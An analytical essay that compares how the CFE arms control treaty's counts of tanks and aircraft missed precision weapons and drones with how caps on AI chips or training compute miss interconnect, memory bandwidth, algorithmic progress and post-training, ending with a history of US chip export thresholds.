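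NATO hit 97% of its targets and used just under two weapons on each. But according to the journalist Tim Ripley, a US Air Force study found that many of the American guided weapons had performed with mixed effectiveness, although Tomahawk cruise missiles had been remarkably accurate. Both accounts can be true, because at that rate nearly half the weapons could have missed while NATO still hit 97% of its targets.

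In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reports that most of about 7,000 strike sorties used precision weapons. This is a share of flights, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of munitions in Bosnia. A heavy bomber can drop dozens of unguided bombs in one sortie, so the guided share of munitions in Kosovo may have been much lower. In the *Kosovo After-Action Review* (1999), US Defence Secretary Cohen and General Shelton, the country's most senior officer, nevertheless told the Senate that it had been the most precise air campaign in history.

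American aircraft flew about 14,000 support sorties, or 70% of NATO's total, which implies about 20,000 overall and nearly three for every strike. Many of the support aircraft were tankers and surveillance planes, which the treaty did not count. The United States also had a near-monopoly on precision weapons within the alliance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*, so two NATO members with the same number of combat aircraft could differ greatly in what they could hit.

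Mobile targets were still difficult to find. An American pilot, writing for the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2019), recalled flying above 10,000 feet to avoid Serbian guns and missiles, and struggling to locate tanks and other armour from that height. The Serbs put out more decoys as the war went on and drove civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules did not allow pilots to attack.

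### Russia catches up

Russia's military doctrine of 2000 relied on the option of limited nuclear strikes to offset the American lead in precision weapons. The doctrine treated this as a temporary solution until Russia had similar conventional weapons. Nikolai Sokov, a researcher in Vienna, describes the policy in *Upping the Ante* (WMD Junction, 2013). NATO had been in much the same position in the early 1980s, when General Rogers called for stronger conventional defences.

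A shortage of money slowed the Russian programmes at first. They sped up after the 2008 war with Georgia, which Russia won, though many observers thought its forces fought poorly. Sokov estimated that Russia had been 10 to 20 years behind the United States in the 1990s, and that by 2013 it was perhaps only five to seven years behind in cruise missiles and guided bombs. He thought the gap in satellite navigation, which many guided weapons need, had shrunk from about 15 years to five or less.

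The CFE Treaty covered very little of this. Its aircraft ceiling included planes that could carry guided bombs, but it did not limit cruise missiles on strategic bombers, short-range missiles on land or any missiles at sea. Two of Russia's best-known precision weapons were therefore outside its limits: the Iskander, a ballistic missile fired from a truck, and the Kalibr, a cruise missile launched from ships and submarines.

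Another treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including those with conventional warheads. From 2000 onwards, some in Russia repeatedly proposed abandoning it. Sokov thought these proposals reflected the military's wish for a conventional version of the SS-20, a missile the treaty had banned. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations (Artese, 2021, *The Crisis Of Conventional Arms Control In Europe And Emerging Technologies*).

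The United States had resisted any measure that might limit its own conventional strike weapons, much as it had refused to discuss naval forces in the CFE talks. Sokov warned that this would leave Russia's strike weapons unchecked too, once it had them. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Russia was attacking Kyiv every day in early December 2026, as part of a campaign of drone and missile strikes on Ukraine. It is doubtful that a ceiling agreed in the 1990s would have prevented this, because Russia later abandoned the ceilings it did accept.

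### How the treaty broke down

The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved by the time the CFE Treaty fully entered into force in November 1992. The treaty still led to the destruction of a large amount of equipment, with estimates ranging from 50,000 to more than 70,000 pieces, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. In July 1992 the parties also accepted politically binding limits on land-based troops, which they had postponed two years earlier.

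The first serious dispute concerned the flanks, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, where tighter limits applied. After the Soviet Union broke up, these limits restricted where Russia and Ukraine could move forces within their own territory. In May 1996 the parties redrew the map of the flank zone but left its numerical limits unchanged.

That December, NATO decided to start membership talks with former Warsaw Pact states. This caused a larger problem, because members of one of the treaty's two groups were about to join the other. The parties signed an adapted treaty at a summit in Istanbul in November 1999. It replaced the group ceilings and zones with a ceiling for each state and each territory, and required a host country's consent before foreign forces could be stationed there. The new ceilings applied to the same five categories of platform.

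At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its remaining forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified the adapted treaty by 2004, but NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia kept its promise. Russia reduced its munitions stocks in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006. The disputes over breakaway regions in both countries remained, and the adapted treaty never entered into force.

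In June 2007 Russia demanded concessions on six points, including lower ceilings for NATO and at least temporary application of the adapted treaty, but did not get them. President Vladimir Putin announced in July that Russia would suspend the original treaty, and on 12 December it stopped inspections and detailed exchanges of data. It went to war with Georgia the following year. New talks in 2010 and 2011 failed over Georgia and Moldova, after which NATO's members stopped applying the treaty to Russia.

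Russia kept attending meetings of the treaty's standing committee until March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea. It formally withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". Suspension is weaker than withdrawal, and some governments said they could reverse the suspension if Russia returned or the war in Ukraine ended. By the end of 2023, 19 of the 29 remaining parties had formally given notice that they were suspending the treaty.

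### How far was technology to blame?

Russia gave three reasons in its notice of withdrawal: new states had joined NATO without a change in the treaty's groups, NATO members had not ratified the adapted treaty, and other actions, in particular transfers of conventional arms, had undermined the treaty's aims. Graef presumes that the last point referred to arms for Ukraine. Russia did not cite the treaty's lack of limits on precision weapons, sensors or networks.

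Russia's earlier complaints, as Wilcox lists them, were similar: NATO's enlargement, the unratified adaptation of the treaty, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. The complaint about missile defences comes closest to being about technology outside the treaty, but Wilcox concludes that Russia left mainly because it wanted to dominate its neighbours and was increasingly using its armed forces to do so. The sequence of events supports him, since the adaptation stalled over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and Russia gave up its last role in the treaty after sending troops into Ukraine.

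Russia's demand in 2007 for lower NATO ceilings on tanks and guns also suggests that it still thought these platforms mattered.

Artese puts more weight on technology, arguing that it had made Europe's arms control agreements obsolete and conventional weapons harder to count. But she also describes the political disputes, and her argument explains why the treaty had become less useful better than it explains why Russia left. Graef argues that irreconcilable political differences prevented governments from updating the treaty for new technology, and that without reform it became less and less relevant. Technology may therefore have made the treaty easier to give up, because the treaty covered a shrinking part of what armies relied on.

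A better list of weapons would probably not have saved the CFE Treaty. NATO members would still have refused to ratify the adapted treaty while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. If Russia had withdrawn them, the adapted treaty could have entered into force without any limits on cruise missiles.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October 2026 that its drones had killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Rushton, 2026). Monthly totals ranged from about 26,200 in February to almost 34,000 in March. The ministry said that every case was on video in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield command system, and that Brave1, a defence technology agency, had verified each one (h.ua, 2026).

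Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones made over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the Ukrainian military with 2.5% of its personnel, claim 35% of hits on enemy targets (Radio Svoboda, 2026). The two figures are compatible because many other Ukrainian units also fly drones.

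If the figures for the drone branch are right, each of its members accounts for about 21 times as many hits as the average member of the rest of the armed forces. This is partly because the rest includes drivers, medics and many others who seldom fire at anything. Even so, a drone pilot and a clerk would count the same under a treaty that limited only the number of soldiers.

These numbers all come from one side in the war, and the method probably favours drones. Drones film their own attacks and artillery shells do not, so a count based on video will miss more artillery hits. A drone may also get credit for finishing off a vehicle that a mine had already stopped, but it may get none for finding a target for a gun. The share of strikes also differs from the share of casualties, because many strikes hit vehicles, buildings or nothing important.

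Ukraine's General Staff put total Russian casualties at about 1.58 million in late October. That total is plausible, since the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated 1.4 million through June 2026, as Averre (2026) reports in *Putin's Ukraine peace plan*. But the institute's estimate is not evidence for the proportion of casualties that Ukraine attributes to drones.

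Small attack drones also combine steps that the Soviet designs of the 1980s divided between aircraft, control centres and launchers. Each drone carries a camera and an explosive charge, so its operator can search for a target and steer the drone into it. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 6 minutes to cover 10 km, and a vehicle moving at 20 km/h travels 2 km in that time. But the operator can change the drone's course, so the target's movement matters much less than it does to a gun crew firing at map coordinates. The radio link remains a weak point because jamming can cut off the picture or the controls.

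The CFE ceilings would have covered few of these drones. A drone that explodes on its target is effectively a munition, and munitions had no ceiling. Many small drones fly on rotors, so they would not meet the treaty's definition of a combat aircraft.

Counts of tanks and guns were a poor guide to how the war in Ukraine would go. Russia had several times as many tanks as Ukraine's 858 before its full-scale invasion in February 2022, yet it failed to win quickly. By February 2025 Ukraine had retaken half the territory that Russia had seized since the invasion, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Fact Sheet* (2025), and Averre writes that Ukrainian counterattacks regained more ground in 2026.

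Drones cannot explain all of this, because Russia's advance on Kyiv failed in the spring of 2022, before either side used small attack drones on anything like the present scale. Poor Russian planning, Ukrainian resistance and Western weapons all contributed. The traditional platforms also still had value, and both governments argued in detail over tanks and guns in their negotiations that spring.

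### Proposals for a wider count

Several people tried to bring new technology into European arms control before the full-scale war in Ukraine. In August 2016 Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, called for new agreements that would set regional ceilings, take account of small mobile units and their transport, and include new weapons such as drones. His proposal would have considerably widened the range of capabilities counted, but it needed agreement between Russia and NATO, which were already in dispute over Crimea and eastern Ukraine.

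Sokov had proposed something less ambitious in 2013. He advised against ceilings on the number of long-range precision weapons, for three practical reasons. First, small numbers matter, since 100 extra tanks would make little difference to the balance in Europe but 100 launchers with guided weapons might. Second, the weapons are small and can have the same dimensions as unguided ones, so inspectors would need intrusive access to tell them apart. Third, ships and aircraft can quickly bring them into Europe from Siberia or the United States, so a regional limit would be easy to get around.

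He wanted states to tell one another about these weapons instead. They would exchange technical data, give notice of large movements and exercises, and estimate how long it would take to bring weapons to Europe from elsewhere. States might later adopt loose limits on how many of these weapons they could concentrate in one area. The scheme would include naval weapons and could extend to air and missile defences, because a state that can block retaliation may be more willing to strike.

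Sokov's scheme would have built on the Vienna Document, a political agreement under which European states exchange military information and announce exercises. The scheme would have given some warning of a build-up without restricting the weapons. He expected American domestic politics to be a major obstacle. Russia has since stopped supplying the annual information on its forces that the document requires, as it confirmed publicly in March 2023, so even this modest approach would have to start over.

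Artese suggests writing agreements that governments can update constantly as technology changes. The CFE Treaty's standing committee already had a limited power of this kind, but it needed consensus, so a political quarrel could block it. A new committee with the same rule would have the same problem. Graef thinks that arms control may become useful again after the war, and that any new system must deal with long-range precision weapons and uncrewed systems, which he notes play a growing role in surprise attacks.

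### Ceilings in the Ukraine peace talks

The most recent government discussions of new ceilings have been about Ukraine. An early Russian draft from 2022 would have limited Ukraine's army to 50,000 people, including 1,500 officers, and banned missile systems with a range of more than 250 km, according to UNITED24 Media. A longer draft, dated 15 April 2022, contained rival figures from the two sides.

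| Limit | Ukraine before the invasion | Russian proposal | Ukrainian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 196,600 | 85,000 | 250,000 |
| Tanks | 858 | 342 | 800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 2,381 | 1,029 | 2,400 |
| Artillery pieces | 1,818 | 519 | 1,900 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 354 | 96 | 600 |
| Range of rocket launchers | – | 40 km | 280 km |

The pre-war figures come from a copy of the Institute for the Study of War's table, *Fact Sheet Istanbul Protocol Draft Agreement of April 15 2022* (2025). The Ukrainian proposals come from reports in the Kyiv Independent and Euromaidan Press.

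Russia's proposal would have cut Ukraine's tanks by 60% and its artillery by 71%. Ukraine's proposal would have cut only 58 tanks and allowed more guns and rocket launchers than Ukraine had.

Unlike the CFE Treaty, the draft limited weapons' capabilities as well as their numbers. A launcher with a range of 280 km can reach an area 49 times as large as one with a range of 40 km, so the argument over range mattered at least as much as the one over numbers. Reports differ on what the range limit covered. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, applies Russia's proposed 40 km limit to rocket launchers, while the Kyiv Independent applies it to missiles generally. The Institute for the Study of War's table instead shows a Russian ban on missile systems with a range above 280 km, which may be Ukraine's proposal misattributed to Russia.

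A range limit would be hard to enforce on launchers that can fire several kinds of missile. It also would not restrict cheap attack drones that fly only a few kilometres, which Ukraine says now carry out most of its strikes near the front.

The two sides never completed the 2022 draft, but in February 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff called it a "guidepost" for new negotiations. That June Russia published a memorandum demanding strict limits on Ukraine's armed forces, along with permanent neutrality and recognition of the territory Russia had annexed.

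Later plans concentrated on the number of soldiers. An American plan of November 2025 would have capped Ukraine's armed forces at 600,000 people, and a European counter-proposal raised the cap to 800,000 in peacetime. During talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, Ukraine asked Western governments to fund 800,000 troops for ten years after the war, according to an AFP report cited by DeCamp (2026) in *Ukraine Wants Western Funding for 800,000-Strong Military for 10 Years After War*. Admiral Rob Bauer, formerly NATO's most senior military officer, had said in October that Ukraine should not accept any limit on the size of its forces (Ukrinform, 2026).

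An American package that the Washington Post described in October covered a ceasefire, security guarantees, reconstruction and energy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026). Russia has returned to its prewar demands, which concern where forces may be located more than how many there are. In December 2021 it wanted NATO to station no troops in areas where it had none in 1997, and to keep its weapons out of Ukraine and other former Soviet states, according to ABC News' *Russia dusts off its prewar demands* (2026). Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who also handled Russia's withdrawal from the CFE Treaty, said in November that Russian negotiators had revived the ideas in its December 2021 drafts.

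The Abu Dhabi talks ended without a breakthrough. On 4 December American, European and Ukrainian officials met online to prepare a joint position for the next round, but the parties had not set a date for it.

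## What does a count of AI chips miss?

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers use them for training and inference. In training, a model learns from examples by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In inference, the trained model does a task, such as answering a question or writing a program. A compute cap limits either how many chips someone may hold or how many calculations may go into training a model.

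One common unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's computing capacity with that of Nvidia's H100. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days.

Suppose a cap limits a developer to 1,000 H100s. The developer can still get more out of them by connecting them with faster links, giving them faster memory or running better algorithms. These improvements are force multipliers, like radar or guided shells.

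### Interconnect

To train a large model quickly, developers usually make several copies of it and give each copy a different share of the training data. Each copy computes an update to its parameters. The copies must then combine their updates, or they would become different models. Interconnect is the set of links between chips that carries these updates.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one set of updates takes up 140 GB. A chip that sends its own updates and receives the combined version therefore moves 280 GB. This takes about 6 seconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, and about 26 days at 1 megabit a second.

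If the calculations between exchanges take another 6 seconds, the chips on the fast network complete a training step every 12 seconds, and those on the slow network complete 14 steps a year. A large training run needs many thousands of steps, so the 1,000 chips on the slow network could not train this model together. A cap would still count them the same as the 1,000 chips on the fast network.

The example assumes that the chips exchange full, uncompressed updates after every step and stop calculating while they do. It also assumes that sending and receiving share the link's capacity. If the link could run at full speed in both directions at once, both times would halve. The example treats each chip as holding a whole copy of the model, but a copy would not fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory, so in practice a group of chips holds each copy and divides the traffic. These details change both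 times, but the fast link is still 400,000 times as fast as the slow one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests 1 megabit a second as an illustrative limit on links between groups of chips. It bases its calculation on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s, with a step every 6.2 seconds. To keep up, each group would have to send about 131 GB a second and receive as much.

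Inference needs far less bandwidth, because only text has to enter or leave the group, in the form of tokens (words or fragments of words). Scher and Thiergart estimated that this takes at most 85 kilobytes a second for the same 128 chips, about 1.5 million times less than training. A developer could therefore connect groups of chips with links so slow that the groups were almost useless for joint training but could still answer users' questions at normal speed. Images and video would need faster links.

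Engineers can narrow the gap by making the copies communicate less. The copies can train separately for many steps before combining their updates, and the developer can compress those updates. In one experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well as normal when its copies combined updates once every 500 steps. With 1.1 billion parameters, the results were slightly worse at 125 steps and worse again at 500. Another team compressed updates 117-fold without loss, but only in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an existing model.

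From these results, Scher and Thiergart guessed that developers could probably cut communication 10,000-fold by combining the two approaches. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the slow link would then need an average of 224 seconds per step instead of 26 days, which is still about 40 times as long as a full exchange over the fast link. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much smaller than the leading ones, so the gap may since have narrowed further.

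Another way to train over slow links is to divide the model into consecutive sections and give one to each group of chips, so that the groups pass on only their intermediate results. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a very large model divided among 128 groups would process 12.5 tokens a second over links of 1 megabit a second, or 1,250 if compression improved this a hundredfold. Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

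They doubted that better methods would reduce the needs of training to those of inference. A change in how developers train models could matter more. If training consisted mostly of generating text for the model to learn from, separate groups of chips could do it over slow links, because they would only have to send the text.

Interconnect is as hard to score as the radar in the earlier example of a networked force. It adds nothing to a single chip running a small model, but it determines whether 1,000 chips can train a large one.

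### Memory

A model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and calculate with them. When it serves one user, the reading takes much longer than the calculating, so the speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its attached memory:

Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

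An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB, and the chip has to read all of it to generate each token, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, or two per parameter, and the H100 can do enough arithmetic for about 7,000 tokens a second. More than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is therefore idle. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate text no faster.

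The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads 4.0 TB a second from memory. It can generate up to 57 tokens a second with the same model. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would count it as about 0.15 of an H100. A developer who filled the cap with H20s could have almost seven times as many chips as one who filled it with H100s, and about eight times the total capacity for generating tokens.

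Nvidia's H200 has the opposite effect on a count. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but its memory reads 4.8 TB a second, which raises the limit to about 69 tokens. The CFE Treaty similarly counted the M60A3 tank as one M-60 despite its better aiming equipment.

A chip can produce more tokens per second when it serves many users together, because it reads the parameters once and uses them for everyone. With 50 users, the H100's limit rises to about 2,400 tokens a second in total, though each user still gets at most 48. The real total is lower because the chip must also store and repeatedly read a record of each conversation. An H100 has only about 10 GB left for these records after loading the 70 GB model, so the size of its memory matters as well as the memory's speed.

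Measurements of Llama 3.1 405B show the effect of processing many tokens with each reading of the parameters. According to figures that Scher and Thiergart took from Meta's paper, 16 chips could process about 5,000 tokens of user-supplied text a second, but generate only about 1,000. A model can process many supplied tokens at once, but must finish each new token before it starts the next.

Faster generation can also make a model more capable in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can use compute after training to improve a system's answers, for example by letting it reason for longer. A model that works through a problem in 10,000 tokens takes about three and a half minutes at 48 tokens a second, and less than two and a half minutes at 69.

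Software can also loosen the memory limit. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. If the 70 GB model had to read only a tenth of its parameters per token, the limit for one user would rise from 48 to about 480 tokens a second on the same chip, though the whole model would still have to fit in memory.

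### Algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of computation yields. Developers raise it by changing a model's design, training method or training data. If efficiency triples every year, after three years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. A developer with 1,000 H100s could then match what 27,000 would have achieved in the same time with the original algorithms.

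The tripling is estimated from past progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 230 models and found that algorithms had improved about 20,000-fold in nine years, or about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

More recent work disputes what such figures mean under a cap. Developers were using more and more compute during the years these estimates cover, and some algorithms bring larger gains in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the historical gain, which they put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, to particular innovations. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference.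 Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small training runs.

Much of the rest seems to depend on scale. The largest single gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that it needed about 77 times as much for the larger training runs of 2017.

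Extrapolating from experiments to the scale of 2023 can account for a 3,360-fold gain. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. But the models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and it still leaves a factor of more than six unexplained.

Sanderson and colleagues also separated innovations that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute. In their tests on small models, innovations of the first kind together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain. Those of the second kind made the smallest models worse and at best made no difference to the larger ones they tested.

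Better data may matter more than better training methods and model design when training uses little compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public data, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that scale, data had improved efficiency 12-fold, and training methods and model design had improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They warned that careful data selection might help large models less, and that better designs might mainly help by making very large training runs possible.

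The table applies these estimates to a cap of 10²⁴ operations. The annual rates in the first two rows are averages calculated from the published totals.

| Source | Gain per year | After three years, 10²⁴ operations buy what this many bought at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | Less than 1.5-fold | Less than 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Patel and Han, small training runs | 1.9-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
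| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is more than 60 times the lowest. The rates for small runs probably understate what a developer could gain at 10²⁴ operations, which is 100,000 times as many as Patel and Han used. Estimates from other methods also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many tests of AI on a common scale, estimated algorithmic progress directly from pairs of models and got estimates from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

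### What a fixed cap does to the gains

A cap stops developers from getting the extra benefit that existing algorithms bring at larger scales. Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how much this might matter in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a roughly threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

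But some of this gain exists only because the 2026 model used more compute. To measure the gain under a cap, the company should run its 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model, the gain is 2.5-fold. If that gain recurs every year, the effective compute available under a fixed cap grows about 16-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold if the yearly gain is threefold.

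Davidson concludes the correction is probably small, because he guesses companies compare each new model with one only a few months older. It would be much larger for historical estimates that compare algorithms across a decade of growing budgets. He asks companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would show how quickly a cap becomes less effective.

Developers could save up ideas that need more compute than a cap allows, then use them once someone lifted or broke the cap. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn of a similar backlog if a limit on model quality left research on algorithms free to continue. Others could steal the unused ideas, or a company could use them to catch up very quickly once the limit no longer applied to it.

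### Evidence from pretraining loss

Another way to track progress is to measure the trained model instead of counting the chips used to train it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. This loss reflects compute, algorithms and data together.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after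 that, about seven times as fast.

This faster progress does not translate directly into a new rate of algorithmic efficiency, because the measurements plot loss against each model's release date and do not separate better algorithms from more compute. gw (2026), in the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation for the timing. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied its accumulated research all at once and quickly trained several larger models. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly delayed progress, and the earlier part understates what the company had learned.

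The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, though the blog's author doubts it. OpenAI used a small set of test data taken from its own code.

Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of later training. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. Much of that progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring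 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response to Pachocki, makes the general point that pretraining loss does not depend on later training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this stage can add. Downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable reasoning models did overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether the leading companies' private models would follow the same pattern.

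A cap on pretraining operations would miss reinforcement learning, which is a large source of progress. A cap on chips would restrict both, since they run on the same hardware. But models generate a great deal of text during reinforcement learning, so faster memory would let the same number of chips do more of this training.

### How much hardware does a new algorithm need?

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a strict enough cap might also slow algorithmic progress. To study this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Where the data allowed, he worked out how many operations the experiments in each innovation's original paper had taken and how fast the hardware was. He then counted how many of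 the innovations would have fitted under a given cap.

About half of the algorithmic advances that Barnett studied would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. A limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2, would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His examples show how little hardware some important ideas needed. The last column counts an H100 as 10¹⁵ operations a second.

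| Innovation | Purpose | Operations in experiments | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Lets a model process many tokens at once | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| AdamW | Improves how training adjusts parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.33 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a model's internal values stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
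| FlashAttention | Reduces how often a chip must use its main memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

Of these six, only ZeRO would have exceeded a cap of eight H100s. It needed many chips because it was designed to make large numbers of them work together, but it used few operations, so a cap on total operations would have allowed it. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model.

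Counting every innovation equally may make the caps look more effective than they would have been. The transformer brought one of the largest gains of the period, and its inventors tested it on eight older chips with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. But much of its benefit appeared only in larger training runs. A strict cap might have allowed the transformer's invention but kept its users from getting most of the gain.

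Other limitations work in the opposite direction. Barnett could count only published experiments, so he missed the failures before them and often the later work showing that an idea still helped in a large model. He also had no data on private research at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he left out reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. But researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier or use the same chips for longer.

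Caps may stop more innovations in future, because new ideas are taking more hardware to develop. Among the innovations in the study, the speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year, and the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. Barnett calculated that if this continued until 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and, unless it used a negligible number of operations, about 10²⁴ operations. A cap of 1,000 H100s would then stop about half of new innovations in their original form, though it would still be far below the hardware that companies used to train their leading models in 2025.

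## What happened when chip export rules measured some properties and not others?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed which chip properties it measures several times. Its export rules are the nearest real test of how the choice of measure affects a limit on AI hardware. They differ from an agreed ceiling because China never consented to them, the United States set no limit on its own chips, and Nvidia wanted to sell China whatever the rules still allowed.

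### October 2022: computing speed and links

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set two conditions in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both. Its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, in both directions combined, and its computing score had to be at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. The Bureau would refuse most licence applications.

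These thresholds were close to the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100. The A100 scores 4,992, and its links carry 600 GB a second. The H100 far exceeded both thresholds, with a score of about 15,800 and links that carry 900 GB a second.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that fell short on either. A chip with slow enough links could have any computing score. In November 2022 Nvidia began offering China the A800, a version of the A100 with links slowed to 400 GB a second, and in 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with links slowed to the same speed. Both kept the computing speed that matters for AI.

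The rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, and expressly left traffic between a chip and its memory out of the link rate.

### October 2023: computing speed and density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link threshold. It had learned that chips outside the 2022 rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the link measure, but the new thresholds don't include one, and its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), announced the removal.

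The new rule kept the threshold of 4,800 and made reaching it sufficient by itself to require a licence. It called the score "total processing performance" and added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

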